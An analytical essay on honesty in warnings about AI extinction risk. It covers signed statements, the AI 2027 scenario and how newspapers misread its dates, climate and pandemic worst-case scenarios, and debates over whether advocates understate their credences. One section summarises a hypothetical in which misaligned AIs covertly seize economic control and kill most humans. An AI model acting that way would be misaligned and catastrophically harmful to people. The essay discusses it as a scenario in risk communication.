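At least one signatory, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. Within days of the announcement, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the press coverage had surprised him. He thought AI posed a risk similar to those of pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but not worth panicking over, and he had understood the statement to mean that. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

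Schneier took the statement to be milder than it was. He saw the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war as its main point, much as its defenders say readers should. Critics could cite this as proof that the one-sentence statement was confusing, since even an expert misread it, but they worry about readers making the opposite mistake.

His signature probably misled more people than the wording did. The statement presupposes that AI might cause extinction, so anyone who saw his name would have assumed that he thought so too. He apparently overlooked this, so he wasn't lying or paltering. He also quickly corrected the record in a blog post, although far fewer people must have read it than the headlines.

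Two years later, Schneier endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calling it "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI" on their website. He adds that both skeptics and believers need to understand the arguments. He doesn't say whether he is a skeptic or a believer, and the endorsement doesn't contradict what he wrote in 2023.

Readers may still take the endorsement as agreement, given the book's title and the other endorsements around it. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general quoted on the same page, prevented this by writing that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction". His endorsement is a good example of how to endorse a book without implying agreement.

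### What signers of the pause letter believed

Two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published a longer open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter gained over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signers why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers.

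Almost none of these signers had much hope that a pause would happen, and only a few shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Many were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs and careless engineering. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read the whole letter. James Koppel, who was extremely worried about existential risk, argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build it.

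Most had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that people obviously don't agree with everything in a document like this, and sign if they agree with it on average. If the public understands signatures this way, a name under a letter suggests only general support. If it doesn't, someone who signs while disagreeing with almost every line gives a much less accurate picture of their views than someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and says that AI could kill everyone.

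The sample is small and consists mostly of people who chose to reply and either had public email addresses or worked at MIT, so it can't show what 50,000 people believed. But together with Schneier's post, it is a good reason not to treat a list of signatures as a count of people who fear extinction. A one-sentence statement should reduce this problem, because signers have no other lines to agree with instead, though it didn't in Schneier's case.

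### Four tests

These arguments and cases suggest four tests for whether a speaker is to blame for misleading people with a true warning: what the speaker intended, whether the speaker could have foreseen the misreading, how much the audience relies on the speaker, and whether the speaker is willing to correct the misreading.

The speaker's intention matters most. Speakers are being deceptive if they want listeners to think their credence in extinction is higher than it is, even if the attempt fails. Outsiders can rarely observe this intention directly, but speakers can check themselves by asking whether they would be disappointed if everyone in the room learned their real credence. If so, they are probably relying on listeners to overestimate it.

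A foreseeability standard covers speakers who don't want to be misunderstood but have reason to expect it. Someone will misunderstand almost any talk, so the test should be whether a substantial share of ordinary listeners would. Existing experiments on inference don't show whether this happens with warnings about extinction, but a speaker can find out by asking a few people after a talk what probability of extinction they think the speaker would give. If most say 60% and the speaker's estimate is 10%, the speaker can no longer call the misunderstanding unforeseeable.

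An audience relies more on a speaker's belief when it can't check the argument itself. If a philosopher sets out an argument premise by premise, readers can judge it for themselves, and the philosopher's own credence matters less. But most listeners can't check the reasoning of a senior researcher at an AI company who says the technology might kill everyone, so they treat the researcher's belief as evidence.

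Doctors are in a similar position when they describe risks to patients. A BMJ blog post considers research suggesting that people may hear a figure as a minimum. A patient told that 90% of people survive an operation may hear "at least 90%", and one told that 10% die may hear "at least 10%". Both statements are true, but the second makes the operation sound riskier. The post argues that describing treatments this way is presumptively wrong because it violates a duty of proper disclosure.

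Experts can also fail people who rely on them by leaving out the worst case. In *The Ethics of Scientific Communication under Uncertainty* (2014), Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer discuss the sea-level projections that the UN's climate panel published in 2007. The panel's main figures left out the possibility that the ice sheets would flow faster, which scientists couldn't yet model well, and some readers may have underestimated the danger as a result. The paper proposes five principles for scientists in this position: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how they reached their conclusions, and a clear account of how uncertain those conclusions are. By these principles, an expert who fears extinction should say so even if the probability is hard to estimate, and should make the uncertainty clear.

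Willingness to correct is the easiest test for an outsider to apply. A speaker passes by answering "How likely do you think it is?" directly and fails by changing the subject. A correction in the message itself is better than a later one because it reaches everyone who hears the warning.

Intending to mislead is enough to make a speaker blameworthy. A speaker without that intention is still to blame if they could have foreseen the misunderstanding, the audience was relying on them, and they could easily have prevented it but didn't. By this standard, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would be to blame for opening a talk to legislators with "AI could kill every person on Earth" after learning from earlier talks that listeners take this as a prediction. The researcher could avoid blame without reordering the talk by adding "I don't think this is the most likely outcome"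 after the first sentence.

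## What happens when a worst-case scenario is taken for a forecast?

People who publish scenarios often leave a record of what they believed, which can be compared with what the press understood. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, released in April 2025. The scenario's lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

*AI 2027* tells a story month by month. AI systems learn to do all of a leading company's coding, then all of its research, and by December 2027 they are far better than people at every cognitive task. Warning signs suggest that the systems have goals of their own, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company continues, the AIs quietly gain control of both the American and Chinese economies, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown"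 ending, the company switches to a safer design and people survive.

The authors thought the race ending more likely. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they wrote two endings partly because they worried a single one would make them look more confident than they were. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Like Greenblatt, he thinks keeping people alive would require very little from such an AI. So the authors were unsure whether everyone would die even if the earlier events in the story came true.

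### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title was also not the authors' median date for powerful AI. A forecaster's median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single most likely year, and it can come much earlier. Suppose someone gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and a smaller chance in every later year. The mode is 2027, but AGI has only a 30% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and the median is in 2029.

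The authors gave their medians for two milestones. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) covers AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, covers the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

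| Forecaster | Milestone | Median in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| Eli Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| Eli Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting firm | Superhuman coder | 2033 |

The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he and other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began but moved to 2028 shortly before publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the year he considered most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly in about four cases out of five.

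The mode came before the median partly because a story made of likely events leaves out surprises. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a post on the scenario's reception, gives the example of a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. None of these is likely enough to go into the story, but any of them could delay AI, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Max Harms makes a similar point in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, calling the scenario unrealistically smooth and placing the median version of the story around 2030 or 2031.

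These figures give a rough ceiling for the authors' credence in the story's worst ending. If there is one chance in five of events moving this fast, and less than a 50% chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone once it takes over, then extinction on roughly the story's schedule has a probability below 10%, even if every fast case ends in a takeover. The two inputs come from different authors, so the result shouldn't be attributed to either of them. It also doesn't cover catastrophes on a slower schedule. Kokotajlo thought the story's date was unlikely, but he doesn't have moderate credence in catastrophe. He told the New York Times in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

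### How newspapers read it

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that May that he had read it. In December 2025 the team released a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). Several newspapers then reported that the end of the world had been postponed.

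The worst of these articles, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) in the business magazine Inc., opens by saying that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, superintelligence is still months away in April 2027, and people die three years later. The Guardian's story was more careful. The Irish Examiner's version, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, calls *AI 2027* a scenario and the destruction "possible", but still says Kokotajlo is rolling back "his timeline for AI doom".

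The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. It also complained that newspapers had compared the old mode with a figure closer to a new median, which exaggerates how far a forecast has moved. A reader of the Inc. article would think that the forecast for superintelligence had slipped by seven years, from 2027 to 2034, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Some newspapers also attributed the dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, although those dates were based on Lifland's estimates.

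The authors wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong, according to the discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The authors also added a paragraph on their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's dates first.

The authors had made it easy for journalists to make these errors. Lifland told AXRP that the name *AI 2027* had contributed to more fixation on the year than the team anticipated. The team also conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. Anyone choosing a title should expect people to repeat it without the supplements. Still, the authors had published their medians, ranges and code from the start, which is much more than most people who warn about AI disclose. No reader who followed the links could have thought the authors were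 certain.

### The model behind the year

Some critics thought the research made the scenario look better founded than it was. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued that *AI 2027* may have gone viral because it combined a compelling story with seemingly rigorous modelling. The physicist acknowledges that none of the authors had 2027 as a median, and instead criticizes the evidence that 2027 was plausible.

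One of the two forecasting methods extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In April 2025 the most capable systems could usually complete tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and the model assumed that this length would double in 4.5 months. In the version that Lifland and Jurkovic gave 40% to 45% probability, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only

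$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

so the curve reaches infinity in less than four years, whatever the starting point. titotal cites a test by a Reddit user who lowered the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's median for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

The authors admitted that they had built this curve quickly and roughly, but replied that nobody should apply it to absurd starting points and that they had relied more on their other method. Lifland and Jurkovic also acknowledged a bug in the code that had made one median about nine months too early. In May 2025, after feedback from readers, Lifland revised his two methods' medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. His published overall median had been 2030 all along, because he distrusted the models and allowed for factors they might be missing.

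The critique is convincing about the curve, and it shows that precise modelling can make a possible date look calculated. But it doesn't show that 2027 was implausible. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Dan Schwarz called the other authors' forecasts excellently done, although his own team at FutureSearch had a median forecast of 2033.

The authors' medians for AGI first moved later and then earlier.

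| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change to faster coding progress than the authors had expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again and estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. So the delay newspapers announced in January had partly reversed within three months.

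The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also has a year in its title, but this title identifies it as a plan. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) stress that it is not a prediction.

### Schneider's last sentence

Climate scientists have argued for decades about how frightening public warnings should be. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider said that scientists owe the public the whole truth, including every doubt. But he said they also want to prevent a disaster, which requires public support and therefore media coverage, so they have to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts. He said each scientist has to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest".

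People who distrust climate science often stop quoting the interview here, which makes it sound like permission to exaggerate, but Schneider's next sentence was "I hope that means being both."

The ending changes the meaning, but Schneider still described playing down doubts as something that public communication demands. He later advised using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up short statements with longer articles and books. *AI 2027* did much the same by pairing a vivid story with long supplements, but the newspapers' mistakes show how little the supplements help people who see only the story.

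### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

RCP8.5 (Representative Concentration Pathway 8.5) is the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011 so that their results could be compared. The number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The designers placed RCP8.5 near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy, and they warned that none of the four pathways was a forecast. The UN's climate panel didn't use its standard vocabulary for probabilities to say how likely each pathway was.

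Many people nevertheless came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual". The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that this description spread through both the scientific and the popular literature, although RCP8.5 was developed as a high-emissions scenario. The phrase can mean a world in which governments adopt no climate policies, which RCP8.5 does describe, but most readers will take it to mean the future we should expect if nothing special happens. Psychologists' finding that people use "can" for the top of a range doesn't explain this mistake, because "business as usual" presents the extreme as normal.

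In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked colleagues to stop presenting the worst-case climate scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. RCP8.5 generally requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. It leads to almost 5°C of warming, while they thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C. They also argued that exaggerating the likelihood of extreme warming can make cutting emissions seem harder than it is, and so encourage defeatism.

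Some climate scientists objected. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 was the best match through mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil-fuel emissions were falling below the pathway. In 2021 the climate panel agreed with them on the main point, reporting that scientists considered emissions as high as RCP8.5's unlikely given recent developments in energy.

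Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a Wall Street Journal article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument. Correcting an exaggeration late can let opponents present the correction as a retreat, but that isn't a reason to keep the "business as usual" label. Gavin Schmidt, another climate scientist, wrote in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that he would be happy to see the term go, though he didn't think the change very substantive.

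A better defence of RCP8.5 is that people need to study even unlikely extremes. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that if the probability of extreme warming falls more slowly than the damage rises, unlikely disasters can account for most of the expected cost of climate change. *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, makes a related case for research on whether warming could cause society to collapse worldwide or even drive humans extinct.

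Neither argument conflicts with Hausfather and Peters, who objected to how the scenario was labeled, not to research on it. An insurer can test whether it would survive a 5°C rise without expecting one. Similarly, the expected-value argument can justify warning about extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely.

### The reasonable worst case

British emergency planners prepare for a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible form of a danger after they exclude extremely unlikely versions. "Reasonable" limits how bad the scenario can be, but someone reading a headline could easily think it means that the scenario is reasonable to expect.

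In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the British government's reasonable worst case was 65,000 deaths in the UK, and newspapers reported that this many people could die. Officials lowered the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October as they learned more about the virus. By the following spring, 457 people had died. A House of Commons committee later recommended giving the public a most probable scenario as well as the worst case.

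The issue arose again in December 2021, when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus was spreading through England. Scenarios prepared for the government showed deaths peaking at between 600 and 6,000 a day without further restrictions. One of the main sets of scenarios assumed Omicron was as severe as the Delta variant, although early reports from South Africa suggested it might be milder.

Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked Graham Medley on Twitter why nobody had modelled a milder Omicron. Medley, who chaired the government's committee of epidemic modellers, asked what the point would be. He wrote that "decision-makers don't have to decide if nothing happens", and that modellers generally model what they are asked to. Nelson asked whether this meant they modelled only bad outcomes that require restrictions and left out equally likely outcomes that don't. Medley answered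 that they modelled the scenarios useful for decisions.

Medley was right that a planner deciding how many hospital beds to prepare needs to know how bad things could get. But ministers had to decide on restrictions before anyone knew how severe Omicron was. In a hypothetical case where restrictions would do £20 billion of harm, and would prevent £100 billion of harm if the variant is severe and none if it is mild, they are worthwhile only if the chance that it is severe is more than 20%. A minister who sees only severe scenarios can tell how much harm restrictions could prevent, but not how likely they are to be needed.

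By the end of December, modellers had published scenarios with a milder Omicron. England added no major restrictions, and deaths peaked at an average of fewer than 300 a day. This doesn't prove the severe scenarios were unreasonable when the modellers wrote them, because Omicron's severity was uncertain and many people became more cautious on their own.

Relying on one worst case can also leave people unprepared for other dangers. In 2024 the UK's COVID-19 inquiry concluded that planners had focused too much on influenza. It recommended replacing single reasonable worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. People who warn about AI could make the same mistake if they plan only for extinction and neglect a takeover that leaves survivors.

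### Labels, probabilities and corrections

| | *AI 2027* | RCP8.5 | Omicron scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A scenario, with a year as its title | A high-emissions pathway, later "business as usual" | Scenarios |
| Stated probability | Medians and ranges, mostly in supplements | None | None |
| Intended audience | The public and policymakers | Climate researchers | Ministers and officials |
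| Correction | By the authors, nine months after publication | By other climate scientists, after about nine years | By modellers, within about two weeks |

Calling their work a scenario didn't protect any of these authors from having it taken for a forecast. The public learned of the climate and epidemic scenarios secondhand, without the technical context that the intended readers had. *AI 2027* addressed the public from the start, so its writers had more reason to foresee how readers would take a year in the title.

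Publishing probabilities didn't prevent the misreading of *AI 2027* either, but it made the error much easier to correct, because Kokotajlo and Lifland could show exactly what they had believed in April 2025. Nobody had assigned a probability to RCP8.5, so critics first had to estimate how likely it was, and other scientists could reasonably dispute their estimate.

How quickly the mistake was corrected depended mostly on how soon someone needed the answer. British ministers were deciding on restrictions within days, so modellers had to respond quickly. Researchers could use RCP8.5 for years without its label causing an obvious failure, and the more studies used it, the harder it would have been to replace.

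### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate and epidemic models can be checked against data. Officials lowered the swine flu estimate from 65,000 deaths to 1,000 in 14 weeks because they could count cases and deaths. Researchers can compare emissions with RCP8.5 every year. Even Weitzman's extreme warming estimates were partly testable. In 2009 he took the published studies to imply about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. By 2021, after more research, the climate panel estimated a 5% chance of warming above about 5°C.

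Nobody can revise an estimate of extinction from AI in this way, and if the worst case happens, nobody will be left to revise it. The AI Futures Project can measure how quickly AI learns to code, and has changed its dates accordingly. But that speed is weak evidence of whether a misaligned AI would kill people or leave them alone, so Lifland's estimate of less than 50% still rests on argument. An audience that overestimates a speaker's credence in extinction therefore can't rely on events to correct it, as the British public could in 2009, and depends much more on the speaker to do so.

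The cases also differ because RCP8.5 is a set of assumptions that thousands of researchers share, and using it doesn't commit any of them to a view of its likelihood. Mislabelling it misinforms people about the climate. When a researcher warns that AI could kill everyone, listeners want to know what that researcher thinks, so a badly framed talk can misinform them about the researcher's beliefs as well as about AI.

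## Do advocates say less than they believe?

Some people in AI safety make the opposite complaint. They think many of their colleagues privately fear that AI will kill everyone but publicly discuss milder dangers, because the fear sounds strange and they might lose influence by voicing it.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour make this accusation most harshly in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). Leahy was then running the AI company Conjecture. He and Alfour had met many people who thought a halt to AGI development would be ideal but wasn't feasible. These people worried that officials would take them less seriously if they endorsed a halt, so they promoted smaller measures and didn't mention that they thought a halt would be ideal. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, which they defined as hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the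 intent.

They also wrote that in a saner world, all progress toward AGI would already have stopped, and "If we don't, there's more than a 10% chance we all die." As a test, they said that anyone who agreed should say so publicly.

A credence above 10% can still be moderate, so a person could sincerely put the risk of extinction that high while expecting humanity to survive. Leahy and Alfour were therefore criticizing some of the same people as the critics of loud warnings. A researcher who puts the risk at 15% may be accused of exaggerating for opening a talk with extinction, or of lying for talking about bioweapons instead.

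### What the accused replied

Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views on the dangers of AI or the benefits of slowing down. He often said that a coordinated slowdown would lower the risk, but usually added that it would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

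The record supports Christiano on the size of the risk, since he had published detailed estimates six months earlier. His colleague Eric Neyman pointed out that a truck had been circling Parliament Square in London, playing a video of Christiano giving a 10% to 20% chance of AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. Control AI, the campaign group that rented the truck, had a director who also worked at Conjecture.

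Ryan Greenblatt put his own p(doom) at roughly 35%, but denied that the test sentence described what the people accused believed. Many of them thought that measures short of a halt could bring the risk below 10%, and he thought that well-designed safety rules enforced by a regulator could bring it below 5%. Because the sentence combines a credence with a policy, someone can be very worried and still honestly refuse to endorse it. Greenblatt agreed that people should state their views on AI risk clearly, and that it was "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to look respectable and gain power.

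Three years before his own warning drew wide attention, Evan Hubinger wrote that he would press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years. But he didn't think everyone needed to call for a pause, and he thought people had already been fairly open about the risk. Amodei had given a number for it, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

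Others objected to the word "lying". A reader of Leahy and Alfour's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the people they criticized to someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This is honest as long as the campaigner doesn't hide the preference for $20. Daniel Filan observed that people who don't know he takes iron supplements will assume he doesn't, but that he isn't lying by not mentioning them.

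Filan is right that nobody has to volunteer every fact about themselves. But it would obviously help a legislator writing an AI law to know that an adviser thinks there is a 15% chance of everyone dying. Leahy and Alfour's accusation is much weaker against Christiano than against advisers who never mention extinction.

### Policy talk without the fear

Eli Tyre, another commenter, had spoken with a number of people in or near AI policy while evaluating a grant. He thought many of them said only true things but left out beliefs that would sound extreme. For example, they argued for regulation by pointing to AI-designed bioweapons, though he guessed many of them also feared an AI takeover. Tyre would say they were lying only if someone asked them directly about takeover and they implied a lower risk than they believed. He suspected many would do this, but said he had no specific evidence.

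At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, began his answer with "I don't know". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, cited this as an example of someone concealing what he believed. Arthur Conmy first defended Matheny, saying the question was about timing, but later agreed that Matheny seemed to have deliberately avoided discussing the risk. None of them established what Matheny's credence was, and Tyre could only compare the answer with what he expected Matheny to believe. If Matheny had no stable estimate, "I don't know" was accurate.

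In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka continued the argument with OliviaJ, a policy worker who had spent about half a year at Conjecture before moving to Washington. OliviaJ describes a typical public statement that AI has immense potential but also immense risks, and that governments should balance innovation and safety. OliviaJ wouldn't call this lying, but complains that "it doesn't sound like someone who thinks we all might die". Listeners may infer from the calm tone that the speaker has a low credence in extinction, just as they may infer a high one from a talk that opens with it.

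OliviaJ also gives reasons for restraint. Explaining an AI takeover takes a long time, and many steps separate that danger from the law under discussion. OliviaJ had heard secondhand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk, and other staffers had advised against raising it, though without citing examples. Habryka sympathized with people who found the subject too hard to explain, but not with those who hid their beliefs or their connections to the AI safety community. He feared that officials who discovered this later would never trust the community again.

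### The case for bluntness

In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and describes its approach as "simply telling the truth as we know it". It argues that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message will produce laws this drastic. It accepts the risk that officials may take it less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term.

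MIRI's leaders can be this blunt because they are nearly certain. The first person to comment on the strategy put the chance of doom this century below 20%, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80% if there is no global pause. That commenter would give a false impression of their own view by using MIRI's words.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, urges people in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) to name plainly whatever they think is the real problem, and adds that they can do so politely. He describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests' boldest claim was that AI might help Iran build nuclear weapons. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start within three years.

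One of Soares's examples of a courageous sentence is "this is your most likely cause of death". Surprisingly, a speaker with moderate credence could say this truthfully. Suppose a listener would otherwise have a one-in-five chance of dying of heart disease, and no other cause is likelier. If the chance that AI kills the listener first is *p*, AI is the likelier cause when

$$p > 0.2 \times (1 - p)$$

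which is true for any *p* above about 17%. But a listener could easily hear the sentence as a claim that AI will probably kill them, so the speaker should add the number.

Soares calls it cowardly to tell people to worry "even if" the chance is very small when the speaker thinks it is large. He and Yudkowsky make a similar argument about a 5% chance, but the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes clear that their own estimate is much higher.

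Soares is less convincing when he advises people to set aside the dispute over whether the risk is 25% or over 90% and say that the race to superintelligence is reckless. If someone who puts the risk at 25% and someone who puts it at 90% say the same thing, the audience can't form an accurate impression of both their views. One reader replied that, from the 25% perspective, they couldn't honestly just say "this should stop", because some ways of stopping could make things worse.

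### The title and its borrowers

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is very close to what its authors believe. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025) reports that they put the chance of survival at roughly 0.5% to 2% if somebody builds superintelligence. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks they may be overconfident but would do the world a serious disservice by not sharing how confident they are.

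People who are less than certain of extinction overstate their view if they repeat the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without qualification. Mowshowitz wants to insert "probably" before "everyone dies". When he used the title in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he immediately explained that he meant "probably everyone on the planet literally dies".

People can endorse the book without fully agreeing with its title. On Yudkowsky and Soares's website, the former Homeland Security official Suzanne Spaulding tells readers that they "don't have to agree with the prediction" to find the book worthwhile. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, writes that Yudkowsky and Soares make a compelling case that AGI will "almost certainly" lead to human annihilation. Matthew Yglesias recommends the book but doesn't find zero odds of survival credible. Readers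 who see only a list of names would miss these differences, as readers did with Bruce Schneier's signature on the 2023 statement.

A stark title can also make endorsements more powerful. A commenter on *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought the book's title makes people wonder whether its authors are cranks, and that praise from well-known figures is one of the quickest ways to reassure them. A respected endorser who thinks extinction is 15% likely may therefore lend credibility to a claim that it is nearly certain, which is why a qualification like Spaulding's matters.

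Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, invited LessWrong's readers to declare their support for the book in *Statement of Support for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He first summarized the book's thesis as a "terrifyingly high (15%+)" chance of everyone dying if anyone builds superintelligence in the next decade or two. One reader called this summary absurd because the book claims something much stronger. That reader put the chance of an AI takeover at 45% and the chance of extinction after a takeover at 30%, which together imply a 13.5% chance of extinction by that route.

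Shapira then changed the wording to say that the thesis was "likely, or at least all-too-plausibly right". The new wording was closer to the book but concealed what supporters believed. On another version of the post, *We Support If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader replied that their agreement depended on what probability "all-too-plausibly" implied.

### One standard for both errors

OliviaJ suggests that speakers should try to make the listener's impression of the risk match their own belief. People who think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely shouldn't say there is "some chance" of it, and people who think it less likely "shouldn't exaggerate either".

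The table applies this standard to three sentences. The inferred credences are invented, and all the numbers are for extinction if somebody builds superintelligence.

| Sentence | Credence a listener infers | Speaker at 5% | Speaker at 40% | Speaker at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | 95% | Overstates by 90 points | Overstates by 55 | Understates by 3 |
| "There's a serious chance it kills everyone" | 30% | Overstates by 25 | Understates by 10 | Understates by 68 |
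| "AI brings benefits and risks" | 2% | Understates by 3 | Understates by 38 | Understates by 96 |

The first sentence is candid from a speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 98% and badly misleading from one who puts it at 5%, while the third is the reverse. Under Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying, a statement's honesty also depends on the speaker's credence, though they apply the definition only to people who say too little. By that definition, a speaker who puts the chance at 10% is also lying if they open with extinction and can predict that the audience will think they believe 60%.

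Advocates who sound unsure about extinction may actually be unsure. Yudkowsky suspects that people choose milder framings, such as a "worryingly high chance" of extinction, partly because of what they can say in polite company. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a different explanation. His independent impression since 2010 has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, probably everyone dies or is severely disempowered. His all-things-considered view is more agnostic and hasn't consistently reached "probably", so the milder framing describes it accurately. He attributes his difference with Yudkowsky mostly to how confident each thinks a person can be about poorly understood technology.

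Credibility and access are good reasons to choose a subject that officials are ready to discuss. Muehlhauser thinks that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks has come from people working behind the scenes for years. But officials can still get a false impression of what an adviser believes, and as a result they might pass a law that is adequate against bioweapons but useless against an AI takeover. An adviser can avoid most of this problem with one sentence, such as "This bill deals with bioweapons, but I also think there's about a 15% chance that AI kills everyone."

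It isn't clear how much harm such a sentence would do. Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to be more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of its drafters concluded that a milder version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary industry regulation, though he admits that the veto fits both explanations.

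### Which error is more common?

Nobody appears to have measured whether advocates say less than they believe. Most of the evidence that they do is testimony from people who want others to be blunter. MIRI reports, without names or numbers, that many people at other organizations agree with it in private but soften the message in public. Leahy and Alfour likewise describe conversations with unnamed people. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Alfour repeats the complaint, saying that most AI policy organizations worry too much about respectability.

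Soares reports that his team asked about seven national security professionals to comment on the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Some members of Congress also praised it privately, but none had agreed to endorse it publicly. This suggests that some officials are more worried than they admit, although a politician can have many reasons not to endorse a book.

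There is even less evidence about overstatement. One reply to Muehlhauser described strong social pressure among effective altruists to take extinction from AI seriously. The commenter thought someone who secretly considers the idea nonsense might politely say there is a "worryingly high chance" of it. Another reader answered that skeptics may soften their views inside that community while believers soften theirs outside it.

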